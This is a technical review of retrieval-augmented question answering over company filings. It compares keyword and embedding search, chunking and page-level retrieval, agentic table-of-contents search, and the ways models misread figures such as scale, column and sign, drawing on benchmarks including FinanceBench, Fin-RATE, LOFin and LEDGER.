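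The benchmark is more useful for the difference between models that received the gold passage and models that received the top five search results. Jiang and colleagues contrast a best score of 57.5% with the gold passage and scores below 27% with retrieved ones, but these come from different models. For the same model on single-passage questions, the figures are:

| Model | Gold passage | Best of five search methods | Keyword search with reranking |
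|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-R1 | 57.5% | 10.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5 | 43.0% | 26.2% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.9% | 23.8% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.1% | 8.2% | 3.2% |

The first column covers all 2,500 questions, and the others cover a random 500. Sampling adds about four points of uncertainty either way to GPT-5's 26.2%, far less than the gap. GPT-5 also had web search in the gold-passage test, but this probably made little difference, since GPT-4.1 scored 38.6% without web search and 37.6% with it.

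GPT-5 lost 17 points and Fin-R1, a small model trained for finance, lost 47. Missing evidence can't be the only reason for the difference, because both models could use the same searches. Fin-R1 seems to handle longer inputs poorly. The gold text for a single-passage question averages about 800 words, while five chunks of average length total about 13,000. On questions that compare companies, which need several long passages, Fin-R1 scored only 3.3% even with the gold text.

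GPT-5's score fell from 43.6% to 10.8% on those comparison questions and from 43.5% to 18.8% on questions about several years. These drops are less exact because the retrieval test left out any question that needed more than five passages.

Jiang and colleagues sort the search failures into three kinds. Missing evidence means the search returns no gold passage. A sorting failure means it returns one but ranks it below third. Distractor evidence means a gold passage is in the top three but is the only gold passage among the five the model receives. This last definition doesn't work for questions that have only one gold passage, because it counts even a perfect search as a failure.

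Missing evidence was the most common failure for comparison questions, at 75.4%. For 57.6% of the questions about several companies, the search didn't return passages from every company, so the model lacked evidence for part of the comparison. Ranking errors (7.6%) and distractors (5.0%) were more common in questions about several years, often because a similar paragraph from another year ranked above the right one. Models also mixed up the filings they did have. In one comparison, a model credited Cadiz with the other company's improved liquidity and used 2021 data in an answer about 2020.

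### Keyword search against embedding search

Published results conflict on whether keyword or embedding search works better on filings. On Fin-RATE's single-passage questions, keyword search put the gold passage among its first ten results 41.2% of the time, compared with 30.5% for a general embedding model and 27.4% for one trained on financial text. In the FinanceBench study by Kobeissi and Langlais, keyword search returned a chunk from the right filing among its first five results for 32% of questions, and embedding search did so for 88%. The difference between counting passages and counting filings doesn't explain the reversal, because embedding search also led clearly when Kobeissi and Langlais counted pages.

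The difference could come from the collections. *RARE* (2026) compared BM25 with an OpenAI embedding model in four fields. On Wikipedia, where articles overlap little, the embedding model's first ten results contained 92.8% of the required information, compared with 64.6% for BM25. On financial documents the gap was smaller, at 67.7% and 59.9%. Fin-RATE has about 57 filings per company and FinanceBench about nine, so Fin-RATE should contain more near-duplicates and suit embeddings less. But embeddings led in all four fields, so overlap alone probably wouldn't turn a large lead into a loss.

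The wording of the questions is a better explanation. A language model drafted Fin-RATE's single-passage questions from the passages themselves, following instructions to include the company's name, the year and details specific to the text. BM25 gives rare words like these more weight. FinanceBench's questions use analysts' shorthand, and Kobeissi and Langlais attribute keyword search's poor results to the mismatch between that shorthand and the filings' wording.

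Choe and colleagues' results support this. They searched the same collection of filings with questions from FinanceBench and questions from FinQA, to which GPT-4o had added the company's name and the period. For the FinanceBench questions, hybrid search, which combines keywords and embeddings, found 10% of the evidence pages, while embedding search found 26%. For the rewritten FinQA questions, hybrid search came much closer, finding 30% to embedding search's 40%. The two sets of questions also differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive. Explicit names don't always favour keyword search, either. Fin-RATE's comparison questions name both companies and the year, yet the financial embedding model found a gold passage in its first ten results for 7.8% of them, and keyword search did so for only 4.5%.

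Retrieval also depends on the embedding model. Yousuf and colleagues tested two on the same 10-Ks. BGE-M3, the model used in the FinanceBench study, returned a chunk from the right filing in its first five results for 94% of 120 questions, compared with 77% for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. But BGE-M3 was no better at finding a passage that supported the answer (30%, compared with 33% for OpenAI's model). A strong embedding model may therefore explain the 88% result for filings on FinanceBench, but it would not necessarily improve results on Fin-RATE, which counts passages.

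Another handicap of Fin-RATE's general embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is that by default it ignores everything after the first 256 tokens of its input. Unless Jiang and colleagues split their long chunks further before embedding them, the model would have processed less than a tenth of an average chunk, while BM25 counted every word. The most likely explanation for the reversal is therefore both that Fin-RATE's questions suit keyword search and that its embedding models were weak for chunks of that length. Running BGE-M3 on Fin-RATE with shorter chunks would be a good way to test this.

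Finding more gold passages did not lead to more correct answers, either. After reranking, keyword search had the gold passage in its top five for 39.8% of Fin-RATE's single-passage questions, compared with 32.8% for the financial embeddings, but all four models in the table above answered better with the embeddings. For GPT-5, the whole difference comes from answers that graders classed as failures because they were off-topic, irrelevant or empty. It had 127 of these with keyword search and none with the embeddings. Without them, GPT-5 got 29% right with keyword search and 26% with the embeddings. Excluding failures does not put keyword search ahead for Fin-R1, so the reason for the embeddings' advantage is unclear.

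Combining the two searches did badly in both studies. Kobeissi and Langlais gave each chunk a score of 1/(60 + rank) from each search and added the two. Under this formula, a chunk that ranks 60th in both lists scores 2/120 (0.0167), which is more than the 1/61 (0.0164) for a chunk that ranks first in one list and is absent from the other. When one search is much worse than the other, mediocre results that appear in both lists can therefore displace the better search's top results. The combination found the right filing for 61% of questions, compared with 88% for embeddings alone.

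On Fin-RATE, combining the two searches worked worse than using either alone, with 17.2% of gold passages in the first ten results. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the tiny overlap between the two lists, but that can't be the whole explanation. Keyword search alone had 33.4% of gold passages in its top five, and taking results from the two lists in turn would have kept the top five of each. The way they combined the scores is probably at fault.

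### Labels and filters

The simplest remedy is to add the missing information to each chunk. Yousuf and colleagues put a line with the company, form, section and year at the start of every chunk before computing its embedding. The share of questions with a supporting passage in the first five results rose from 33% to 60% with OpenAI's embedding model and from 30% to 60% with BGE-M3. Putting the same line at the end of the chunk helped less, with shares of 51% for OpenAI's model and 39% for BGE-M3. Having a language model rewrite the question to emphasize the company and year improved results slightly with OpenAI's model and worsened them slightly with BGE-M3.

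Their measurements also indicate why labels work. When they repeated the comparison of pairs with a variant that embeds the label separately and adds it to the chunk's embedding, the pair from the same filing was the more similar one 94% of the time, up from 63%. The company and year in the label mattered most. When the researchers removed both, they found fewer of the right filings and passages, while removing the section title lost only a few passages. The test was small, with 120 questions about four companies, and a language model had chosen the passages that counted as correct. But Dadopoulos, Ladas and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Question Answering*, also got their largest gains on FinanceBench from adding descriptive labels to the chunks, ahead of filtering and reranking. *From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (2026) includes a variant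 in which a language model writes a short introduction to each chunk with the company, period and main metrics.

A stricter method is to use a filter that identifies the company and year in the question and removes all other filings before the search starts. *Towards Expert Financial QA via Self-Improving RAG* (Xiong, Ghezavat and Hirpara, 2026) does this with a list of S&P 500 ticker symbols and a few text patterns for fiscal years, which takes less than ten milliseconds. FinanceBench's experiment suggests how much filtering could help. GPT-4-Turbo's score rose from 19% to 50% when the index contained only the right filing, as it would after a perfect filter.

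Real filters make mistakes, and one that picks the wrong year makes the right page impossible to find, whereas a label only changes the ranking. The Wells Fargo question is about 2020, but its evidence page is in the 2021 report, so a filter on 2020 would have excluded it. Some retailers' fiscal-year labels cause the same problem. *FINSKILLOPS* (2026) keeps a register of each company's filings and the periods they cover, which should help a system match filings by date instead of by label.

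*FinVeriQA* (2026) narrows the search to the company's latest filing and then to one section of it. This suits questions about a company's current risks but would fail on most FinanceBench questions, which are about past years. The system can limit its search this way because it takes numbers from XBRL and searches filings only for information in the prose.

Chi and colleagues adjust the ranking after the search. They train a small model on 31 features, such as how many search methods found a chunk and how many words it shares with the question, to estimate the probability *p* that the chunk is valid evidence. They then multiply the reranker's score by 1 − λ(1 − *p*), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 0.5, a boilerplate chunk with a score of 0.9 and a *p* of 0.2 drops to 0.54, below a chunk with a score of 0.6 and a *p* of 1.

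### Choosing the filing first

Choe and colleagues split the search into two stages, first for filings and then for passages. They tested this on their own benchmark, LOFin, which has 145,897 filings and is about 400 times the size of FinanceBench's index. The filings are 10-Ks, 10-Qs and 8-Ks that 516 companies published between 2001 and 2025. Some of the 1,595 questions come from FinQA and FinanceBench. The rest are new questions that require several filings and are based on templates from an earlier benchmark, SEC-QA. The main experiments used an earlier set of 1,389 of these questions.

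Their system, HiREC, works as follows:

1. In advance, a language model summarizes the cover page of every filing, which contains the company's name, the type of report and the period. The system then computes an embedding of each summary.
2. When a question arrives, a language model rewrites it to remove distracting terms, such as tickers or the names of a company's services.
3. The system ranks the filings by how close their cover summaries are to the question, reranks the best candidates and keeps five.
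4. A second reranker, trained on financial tables, picks the five best passages from those filings only.
5. A language model discards irrelevant passages and decides whether the rest are enough. If not, it writes a follow-up question and the search starts again, for up to three rounds.

The system uses the cover page to choose the filing by company and year, so a chunk containing the balance sheet doesn't also have to match "Adobe" or "2016."

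HiREC retrieved 45.4% of the evidence pages and answered 42.4% of the questions correctly, with GPT-4o writing the answers. Ordinary embedding search with a reranker retrieved 34.8% of the pages and answered 29.2% of the questions correctly. On the FinanceBench questions alone, accuracy rose from 33.3% to 50.0%. When Choe and colleagues removed only the filing-first stage, accuracy fell from 42.4% to 32.8%, so most of the gain comes from choosing the filing first. Removing only the fifth step lowered it to 36.7%.

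One example in the HiREC paper asks for the change in Adobe's operating income from fiscal 2015 to 2016. HiREC first found only the 2015 figure, then detected that the 2016 figure was missing and searched for it. The 2016 filing alone would have been enough, since its income statement shows operating income of $903.1 million for 2015 and $1,493.6 million for 2016, a rise of 65.4%. Yet the paper gives 46% as both the gold answer and HiREC's answer, and marks it correct, so the example is good evidence of HiREC's search but not of its arithmetic.

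Questions that need several filings remained hard. On the SEC-QA questions, HiREC reached only 14.2%, against 9.5% for embedding search. Better search could also raise its overall score a lot, because GPT-4o answered 65.9% of the questions when given the gold pages. HiREC made fewer errors about the company than the other methods, but it still missed more than half of the evidence pages.

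## Finding the right page, note or table within a filing

The 64 10-Ks behind FinanceBench's public questions average 168 pages, according to *Empirical Evaluation of PDF Parsing and Chunking for Financial Question Answering* (El Bachyr, Song and colleagues, 2026). A system that has picked the right filing still has to find the page with the answer, and many searches fail at this step.

Before the search begins, a parser extracts the text from the PDF and another program cuts it into chunks. Either of these steps, or the search itself, can lose the answer.

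### Extracting and cutting the text

A PDF records where each character goes on the page, but usually not which characters form a row or a column, so the parser has to work that out from the positions. El Bachyr and colleagues compared six parsers by running the same search on the text from each. Their main measure was the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average score over all questions. A question scores 1 if the right page comes first in the results, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if third, and so on. On FinanceBench, the best parser (pdfminer) reached 0.646 and the worst (PyPDF2) 0.588. The slowest, Unstructured, took almost two seconds a page, several hundred times as long as the fastest, and came third.

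These scores measure only whether the search found the right page. If a parser drops a column, as in Equibles' copy of Amcor's filing, the page may still contain enough words for the search to find it, but the model then reads the figure for the wrong year.

Splitting a filing into chunks can separate a table from its headings. Amcor's balance sheet has the "in millions" label and the two dates at the top. If a chunk ends halfway down the page, the next one contains the liabilities but neither the units nor the years. The search is then less likely to match it to a question about fiscal 2020, and a model that receives it can't tell which year each column covers. Overlapping neighbouring chunks doesn't reliably help, because the overlap repeats only the last lines of the previous chunk and the headings may be much further up.

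Larger chunks reduce the problem. Kobeissi and Langlais split each page separately into chunks of up to 1,024 tokens, so a statement that fits on one page often stays whole. In *FinAgentBench*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) kept every table in a single chunk with the text around it.

El Bachyr and colleagues also compared six ways of cutting, all with a limit of 512 tokens and a 25% overlap:

| Where the method cuts | Chunks per page | MRR, FinanceBench | MRR, TableQuest |
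|---|---|---|---|
| At paragraphs, then sentences, then words | 2.1 | 0.640 | 0.797 |
| Every 512 tokens | 2.2 | 0.647 | 0.806 |
| At the ends of sentences | 2.2 | 0.651 | 0.819 |
| Where meaning changes, then merges similar pieces | 4.9 | 0.600 | 0.794 |
| Where meaning changes between sentences | 5.8 | 0.606 | 0.795 |
| Where a trained model detects a new topic | 8.1 | 0.658 | 0.833 |

(TableQuest is their own set of 116 questions, which GPT-4o drafted from tables in the same filings. The chunk counts are for the FinanceBench pages.)

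The trained model scored highest on both sets, but on FinanceBench it beat cutting at sentence ends by only 0.007, which is too small a difference to be meaningful with 150 questions, and it produces almost four times as many chunks. El Bachyr and colleagues recommend a 25% overlap because it raised the trained model's score from 0.529 to 0.658. Their other results suggest that this advice is too general, since the paragraph-based method with the same parser scored 0.647 with no overlap and 0.640 with 25%. Overlap probably helps most when the chunks are small.

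The bigger limitation is that the index held only pages that contain an answer. For FinanceBench, these were 168 pages from 84 filings, an average of two per filing, so a search that identified the right company and year had only about two pages left to choose from. The experiment is a reasonable comparison of parsers and methods of splitting text, but it is weak evidence of how well a search can find the right page in a full 10-K.

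Splitting a document along its own structure is an older idea. Jimeno Yepes (2024), in *Financial Report Chunking for Effective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, reported that chunks based on element types, such as headings and tables, gave much better results on financial reports. *StrucChunk* (2026), a paper on legal documents, reports that this method had the highest retrieval scores with half as many chunks. El Bachyr and colleagues found that "structure-aware" methods did worse than simple ones. However, the two methods they describe that way split text where the meaning of neighbouring sentences changes and ignore headings and table borders, so their finding doesn't really contradict the earlier result.

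Another approach is to restore the lost context. *FINSAGE* (Wang, Chi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to summarise each section of a filing and attaches the summary to every chunk of that section. After the search, it also joins a chunk to its neighbours if their embeddings are similar enough. It rewrites tables as sentences about their main trends, which should make the tables easier to find. But these sentences can easily omit the figure needed to answer a question, so the model would still need the original table.

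### Headings and notes

Some systems narrow the search to a section before looking for a passage, so they need to find where the section starts. Every Item heading in a 10-K appears twice, in the table of contents and above the section's text. The first version of *FinVeriQA*'s extractor returned 40 characters for NVIDIA's Item 1A, the risk factors. The repaired version, which chooses the heading with the most text after it, returned 114,916.

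A fault like this is easy to miss. FinVeriQA passes a section to the model whole if it fits within 12,000 tokens, so the model would receive a 40-character heading as the company's complete risk factors. A check for implausibly short sections would catch the fault.

In FinVeriQA's test on 50 questions, a search within one section of the latest filing returned a correct passage among its first five results for 76% of them. Keyword search alone did so for 74%, so the choice of search method hardly mattered once the section was known. The index leaves out tables, so this result applies to prose and not to figures in the financial statements.

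Notes are also difficult because they are far from the statement they explain. An accountant looking for the value of Amcor's buildings finds only a total on the balance sheet, then turns to Note 8. A pipeline searches once, and if the balance sheet ranks above the note, the model gets the total without the detail. FinanceBench's template questions don't draw on the notes, so they can't measure this problem.

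### Right filing, wrong page

Kobeissi and Langlais measured the loss within a filing more directly than anyone else. They indexed all the pages of FinanceBench's filings and searched them for each of the 150 public questions. For a question with the correct filing *d\** and the set of evidence pages *P\**, they calculated two scores from the first five chunks:

- Document recall is 1 if at least one of the chunks comes from *d\**, and 0 otherwise.
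- Page recall is |*P\** ∩ *P₅*| / |*P\**|, where *P₅* is the set of pages in *d\** that the five chunks come from. A question with two evidence pages scores 0.5 if the search finds one of them.

They also ran the search in two oracle settings. In the oracle document setting, the search covers only the right filing. In the oracle page setting, it covers only the evidence pages, so the remaining task is to choose chunks within them. These are the averages over all 150 questions:

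| Search method | Document recall | Page recall |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Small chunks, each returned as part of a larger one | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| SPLADE, a learned keyword search that adds related words | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Question with abbreviations and years spelled out | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Embedding search | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| Embedding search with HyDE | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Embedding search with a reranker | 0.87 | 0.41 |
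| Embedding search with four HyDE passages | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Four HyDE passages and a reranker | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| Trained page scorer | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Embedding search in the right filing only (oracle document) | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Plain embedding search loses 66 points of page recall, and competition from other filings accounts for only 26 of them. It loses the other 40 even when it searches only the right filing, because it returns the wrong pages.

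HyDE, short for hypothetical document embeddings, is meant to reduce the mismatch between the wording of a question and that of a filing. A language model invents a short financial report excerpt that answers the question, and the system then searches for chunks that resemble the excerpt instead of the question. For the Amcor question, an excerpt might mention "trade receivables, net" and "June 30, 2020", the words on the balance sheet. Its figure will almost certainly be wrong, but this does little harm because the system uses the excerpt only for the search. Kobeissi and Langlais also tried writing four excerpts and averaging their embeddings. Both versions found more of the right pages than plain search but slightly fewer of the right filings, perhaps because the wording of an invented excerpt can be closer to another company's filing.

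The reranker re-sorted the top 20 chunks from the original search and kept five. It raised page recall from 0.34 to 0.41 and left document recall almost unchanged, so most of its benefit came from choosing better pages within the right filing. It can't recover a page if all of that page's chunks ranked below 20th.

### A model trained to recognise pages

The best method in the table searches for pages before it searches for chunks. Kobeissi and Langlais took the embedding model BGE-M3 and trained it further on pairs of FinanceBench questions and their evidence pages. Each training step uses a batch of up to 16 pairs. If *s(i, j)* is the cosine similarity between question *i* and page *j*, the loss for question *i* is

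−log [ exp *s(i, i)* / Σⱼ exp *s(i, j)* ]

where the sum runs over all the pages in the batch. The loss falls as the question moves closer to its own page and further from the others. After training, the system picks the 20 pages closest to a new question, then runs ordinary chunk search on those pages only.

On 10-Ks alone, the page scorer reached a page recall of 0.62, compared with 0.56 for plain embedding search within the right filing (the "oracle document" setting). On the 50 template questions, which ask for items from the financial statements, the recalls were 0.81 and 0.68. The oracle document results are therefore not upper bounds, although Kobeissi and Langlais describe them that way. They measure one search method, and a better one can beat them. The maximum recall is 1.0, so the page scorer's gap is 0.45, not the 0.05 given in the paper.

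The scorer probably does well on statements because they look alike from filing to filing. It uses only the first 2,000 characters of a page, which for a balance sheet include the title and the first few rows. On earnings documents, which have no standard form, its page recall was 0.10, compared with 0.36 for the best untrained method, though only 14 questions involved these documents.

The gain is likely to be smaller elsewhere. In each of five rounds, Kobeissi and Langlais trained the scorer on 80% of the filings and tested it on the rest. But the filings come from only 32 companies and the same templates recur throughout, so the scorer had usually been trained on similar questions and often on the same company. The gain also depends on using 20 pages, a number they picked after comparing results on the same 150 questions. With five or ten pages, page recall was 0.48, barely above the 0.46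 of the best untrained method. Sampling error alone is about 8 percentage points either way.

Better page search produced better answers. Kobeissi and Langlais tested Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model by current standards, on the 50 template questions and counted numerical matches. It got 6 right with the best untrained search, 13 with plain search in the right filing, 15 with the page scorer and 17 with the evidence pages. Search errors can't explain the 33 questions it missed with the evidence pages. GPT-4-Turbo scored 85% with the evidence pages in 2023, which suggests that these low scores mostly reflect the small model. A stronger model would probably gain much more from each extra page found.

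Five chunks is also a small number for a modern model. Chi and colleagues gave theirs about 35. On the FinanceBench questions, a single agent's searches found 58% of the evidence, while their full system, in which several specialised agents search separately, found 76%. A version without the last component found slightly more, at 80%. But nearly all of the additional chunks contain plausible figures that don't answer the question.

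### When the same figure is on many pages

LEDGER tests page search on a much larger scale, with 10,000 questions about 494 annual reports. Moslonka and colleagues searched only the right report for each question, as in the oracle document setting. They compared BM25 and SPLADE with ColBERT, which keeps a separate embedding for every token. ColBERT matches each question token with the most similar token on the page and adds up the similarities: Σᵢ maxⱼ *qᵢ · pⱼ*. This suits tables, where a single row label may be the only relevant part of the page.

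| Measure | BM25 | SPLADE | ColBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall at 1 | 0.069 | 0.099 | 0.129 |
| Recall at 3 | 0.185 | 0.208 | 0.279 |
| Recall at 5 | 0.265 | 0.272 | 0.370 |
| MRR | 0.324 | 0.386 | 0.475 |

The recall of 0.370 isn't directly comparable with the 0.60 of Kobeissi and Langlais, because the two benchmarks count pages differently. FinanceBench counts only the pages its annotators recorded, while LEDGER also counts pages that merely mention the figure. A company's revenue may appear in the chief executive's letter, a table of highlights, the MD&A, the income statement and the note on segments. A search that returns only the income statement would then have a recall of 1/5 on LEDGER, even though it found what an analyst needs.

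ColBERT's own scores show that this happens often. Suppose every question had just one relevant page. The recall figures would then mean that the page came first for 12.9% of questions, second or third for 15.0%, fourth or fifth for 9.1%, and lower for 63.0%. Even with every page at the top of its range, the MRR could not exceed

0.129 × 1 + 0.150 × 1/2 + 0.091 × 1/4 + 0.630 × 1/6 ≈ 0.33

The actual MRR is 0.475, so many questions must have several relevant pages. The share of questions with at least one relevant page in the top five is therefore well above 37%, though we can't calculate it exactly from the published figures. For example, the MRR would be about 0.475 if the highest-ranked relevant page came first for 33% of questions, second for 13%, third for 8%, fourth for 6%, fifth for 5% and around twelfth for the rest. In that case, 65% of questions would have a relevant page in the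 top five.

Page search in annual reports is poor, though recall makes it look worse than it is because the same figure can appear on many pages. Moslonka and colleagues also report nDCG, which divides a ranking's score by the best score possible for that question, so a system isn't penalized when a figure appears on twenty pages. nDCG also gives more credit for primary sources than for passing mentions. On this measure, ColBERT scored only 0.333 out of 1 for its first five results.

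Page recall on FinanceBench can understate how often a search finds a usable page. If an annotator recorded the income statement as the source of a revenue figure and the search returns the same figure from the MD&A, page recall counts this as a miss, although the model can answer correctly from the MD&A page.

### Choosing a document type and choosing a passage

In FinAgentBench, a language model first ranks five types of document (10-K, 10-Q, 8-K, earnings call transcript and proxy statement) by how likely they are to contain the answer to a question. It then ranks the passages within one document. Choi and colleagues had finance professionals write the questions, which are about S&P 500 companies, and grade the relevance of each passage. This produced about 26,000 examples.

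The best MRR was 0.892 for document types, from Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.568 for passages, from Claude Opus 4. The models were better at ranking document types, but by less than the difference in scores implies. With only five types to rank, a random order would score (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 5 ≈ 0.46 on average, whereas a random order of the many passages in a 10-K would score far lower. A model can also know from general financial knowledge that executive pay belongs in the proxy statement, without reading any documents, but it has to read passages to rank them.

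Choi and colleagues then trained a smaller model, o4-mini, on examples from the benchmark. Its MRR rose from 0.872 to 0.933 for document types and from 0.526 to 0.587 for passages. Many of the questions are about strategy, risks or management's outlook, so these scores are only indirect evidence of how well models find figures.

### Using the table of contents

People usually find information in a 10-K by looking at the headings and reading the likely section, rather than searching by similarity. Several systems from 2026 let a model use the headings in the same way.

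In *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis*, Ma, Lin and Parameswaran (2026) use a 170-page Walmart 10-K to explain why headings matter. The task is to find the company's average operating income over fiscal 2018 to 2020. A text search for "operating income" returns a passage from the consolidated income statement and another about the U.S. segment. Both contain plausible numbers, and only the headings above them show which one covers the whole company.

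The printed table of contents is usually too coarse for this, so their program, SHED, builds a finer one. It groups headings that share a font, size, numbering style and capitalisation, works out which groups sit below which, and arranges the headings in a tree. Above all, the text assigned to a heading must include everything that belongs to it. Some extra text is acceptable, because a model can ignore an unrelated paragraph but can't use a table it never received. On four datasets from various fields, agents using SHED's trees were on average 3% to 23% more accurate than those using the alternatives, and cost up to ten times less.

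Pulivarthi, Biswal and colleagues (2026), in *RIT-RAG*, provide the most useful comparison on FinanceBench, because they gave the same model several ways to look through the same 364 filings. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model, the results were:

| How the model looks for the answer | Correct answers | Evidence found | Share of text read that was evidence | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
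| Five chunks from one search | 41.3% | 34.7% | 8.0% | 0.4 cents |
| Repeated searches for chunks | 74.0% | 71.0% | 11.5% | 6.3 cents |
| Table of contents of one filing (PageIndex) | 72.0% | 56.8% | 33.1% | 16.6 cents |
| Headings around the search results (RIT-RAG) | 84.0% | 73.2% | 44.7% | 13.3 cents |

The single search found 34.7% of the evidence. This is close to the 34% of evidence pages found in Kobeissi and Langlais's study, although the search methods and measures differ. Letting the model search again doubled the share of evidence found, but almost 90% of what it read was irrelevant.

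PageIndex gives the model a table of contents with summaries and lets it choose which pages to read, so the model reads far less irrelevant text. In this test, however, a search first picks one filing, and the model can't switch to another if that filing is the wrong one. PageIndex's score of 72.0% therefore partly reflects errors in finding the filing, and it might do considerably better if the model were given the right filing.

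RIT-RAG tries to keep the advantages of both. It retrieves 200 chunks from all the filings, but shows the model only the headings of the 50 best-matching sections, with the headings above them and short summaries. The model picks sections to read and can search up to two more times. Walmart's consolidated income statement and a section on its U.S. segment would appear under different headings, so the model could tell them apart before reading either.

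The size of RIT-RAG's lead is less certain than the table suggests. A language model built the finer tables of contents, which also set the chunk boundaries for every method. When Pulivarthi and colleagues built the tables of contents with a different model, repeated searching with GPT-5-mini improved from 76.0% to 80.7%, while RIT-RAG stayed at 84.0%, leaving a gap of five questions. Building the tables of contents for the 364 filings costs about $773 at Haiku's prices, which is worthwhile only for a collection that people will search often.

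PageIndex answered 72.0% of the questions correctly, although it found only 56.8% of the evidence. Some of the correct answers probably came from other pages with the same figure, which also suggests that page recall understates how often a search finds enough to answer the question.

Plain text search can also work if a model chooses the search terms. *Keyword search is all you need* (2026) describes an agent that searches PDFs with command-line tools instead of embeddings and changes its terms when they fail. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with an ordinary search engine. Its agent uses a search tool to find the filing, a "find" tool to locate exact strings inside it, and an "open" tool to display up to 1,800 lines at a time. With GPT-5-mini, the agent answered 92% of the FinanceBench questions, compared with 94% when the same model received the evidence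 pages directly, a difference of three questions.

An agent can search for words that aren't in the question, unlike the keyword search that did so badly in Kobeissi and Langlais's test. If the question uses "AR", the agent can search for "receivable" and open the page around the match to check its headings and units. The "find" tool returns at most two passages per search term, so a common phrase such as "operating income" may still lead to the wrong table unless the agent looks further.

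Suresh and colleagues also report 24.24% for a traditional pipeline and 32.71% for an agent with command-line search tools, but these scores are poor baselines. Neither percentage matches a whole number of correct answers out of 150, so they probably come from a different subset of questions or a different kind of score. Their collection also had only 84 filings, compared with 364 for Pulivarthi and colleagues, and the search results included file names. If the collection kept FinanceBench's original names, such as "AMCOR_2020_10K", the right filing would be easy to recognise. The comparison with the evidence pages is more reliable because it used the same model and the same questions.

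The agent used an average of 114,800 tokens per question, including its reasoning. The filings average about 116,000 tokens, so finding the right page this way takes about as many tokens as giving the model the whole filing once.

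## Reading the exact value

A model that has the right page can still return the wrong number. When Islam and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the evidence pages in 2023, it got 15% of the questions wrong. Across all their tests, wrong answers ranged from slightly off to off by several orders of magnitude. Better search makes these mistakes easier to see. Chi and colleagues found errors of numerical precision only in their own system, because the weaker systems failed at an earlier step.

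### Ways to misread a figure

These are the main ways to get the number wrong, with figures in millions of dollars unless the table gives another unit:

| Error | What the filing shows | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong column | Amcor's receivables: 1,615.9 for 2020, 1,864.3 for 2019 | 1,615.9 for 2020 | 1,864.3 |
| Wrong scale | Adobe's cash for 2015: 876,560, in thousands | $876.56 million | $876.56 billion |
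| Wrong sign | Net income: (250) | A loss of 250 | A profit of 250 |
| Segment taken for company | AMD's revenue for 2022: 23,601, including 6,043 from data centers | 23,601 | 6,043 |
| Similar item | Cash: 900. Cash including restricted cash: 950 | 900 | 950 |
| Similar item | Shareholders' equity: 5,000. Equity including minority interests: 5,100 | 5,000 | 5,100 |
| Rounding | Amcor's receivables: 1,615.9 | 1,615.9 | $1.6 billion |
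| Figure not in the text | Sales for 2021 and 2022 only | "Not found" for 2020 | Any number |

(The examples of sign, cash, equity and missing sales are invented.)

Most of these wrong answers are real figures from the filing, so they look plausible, and a search of the filing will find them. *FinanceComplexQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about financial documents, describes the same pattern, with answers taken from the right table but the wrong row, or from the right company but the wrong period.

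Similar items are hard to tell apart without some accounting knowledge. Restricted cash is money the company holds but can't freely spend, such as a deposit pledged as collateral. A balance sheet often lists it separately from ordinary cash, while the cash flow statement ends with a total that includes it. Minority interests are outside investors' stakes in the company's subsidiaries. Many balance sheets show equity both with and without them, a few rows apart.

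Parentheses mean that a number is negative, but whether the sign belongs in the answer depends on the question. A cash flow statement may show capital spending of $400 million as (400) because the money went out. If the question asks how much the company spent, the answer is $400 million, without the negative sign. But dropping the parentheses from a net loss would make it look like a profit.

*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) measures how often small models make several of these errors. Its benchmark, Filing-Evidence, has 1,000 questions about 90 recent 10-Ks and quarterly 10-Qs from 45 large US companies. For each question, a model receives three pages and must return the value, its scale, the page number and an exact quote containing the value. A program checks that the quote is on the page and that the value is in the quote. Nandula tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download,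 each small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Their accuracy on the answerable questions ranged from 17.1% to 82.7%.

Together, the ten models gave 944 wrong answers that passed the check. In 57% of these, the digits were right but the scale or unit was wrong. Another 30% gave the wrong figure from the right row, and 13% gave a figure for a different item. Scale errors probably make up a smaller share of all mistakes, because the check can't detect them but rejects many other wrong answers, such as those with a misquoted line. The count excludes sign errors because Nandula doesn't grade the sign, as companies display negative values inconsistently.

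Qwen3.5-9B, the most accurate of the ten models, gave a wrong answer for Bank of America's "net change in derivatives" for the first nine months of 2025. It answered −2,874, but the correct answer is 3,145. The row contains four figures: (1,496), 636, (2,874) and 3,145. The columns are most likely three months of 2026 and 2025, followed by nine months of 2026 and 2025. If so, the model gave the nine-month figure for 2026 instead of 2025.

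Accuracy across the ten models averaged 79% for current-period figures in the main statements and about 67% for prior-period figures, which are usually one column away. Ministral-3-8B's accuracy fell from 93% to 65%. Segment figures were much harder, at 46%. Spörer found that people also confuse segment figures with company totals, particularly when the table is in a subsection about one division. Figures in prose were the hardest, at 41%, perhaps because sentences have no row and column labels.

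For 125 of the questions, the figure wasn't on any of the three pages. The models correctly reported this between 78% and 100% of the time. They also gave 73 answers to these questions that passed the check. The check requires the number to appear in a genuine quote, so the models had copied a figure for something else rather than making one up.

Reasoning before answering reduced the number of wrong answers that passed the check for all five ranked models with a reasoning mode. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the number fell from 112 to 56 when Nandula switched the model from low to high reasoning effort. Qwen3.5-9B became less accurate overall, mainly because it often reached its 8,192-token limit before answering.

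Asking the model again after a failed check was less useful. It raised accuracy by up to 3.9 points, but for most models it also increased the number of wrong answers that passed. A model can satisfy the check by finding a line that contains its wrong number. Nandula suggests requiring the model to also quote the column heading and the statement of units, which would target the two most common errors.

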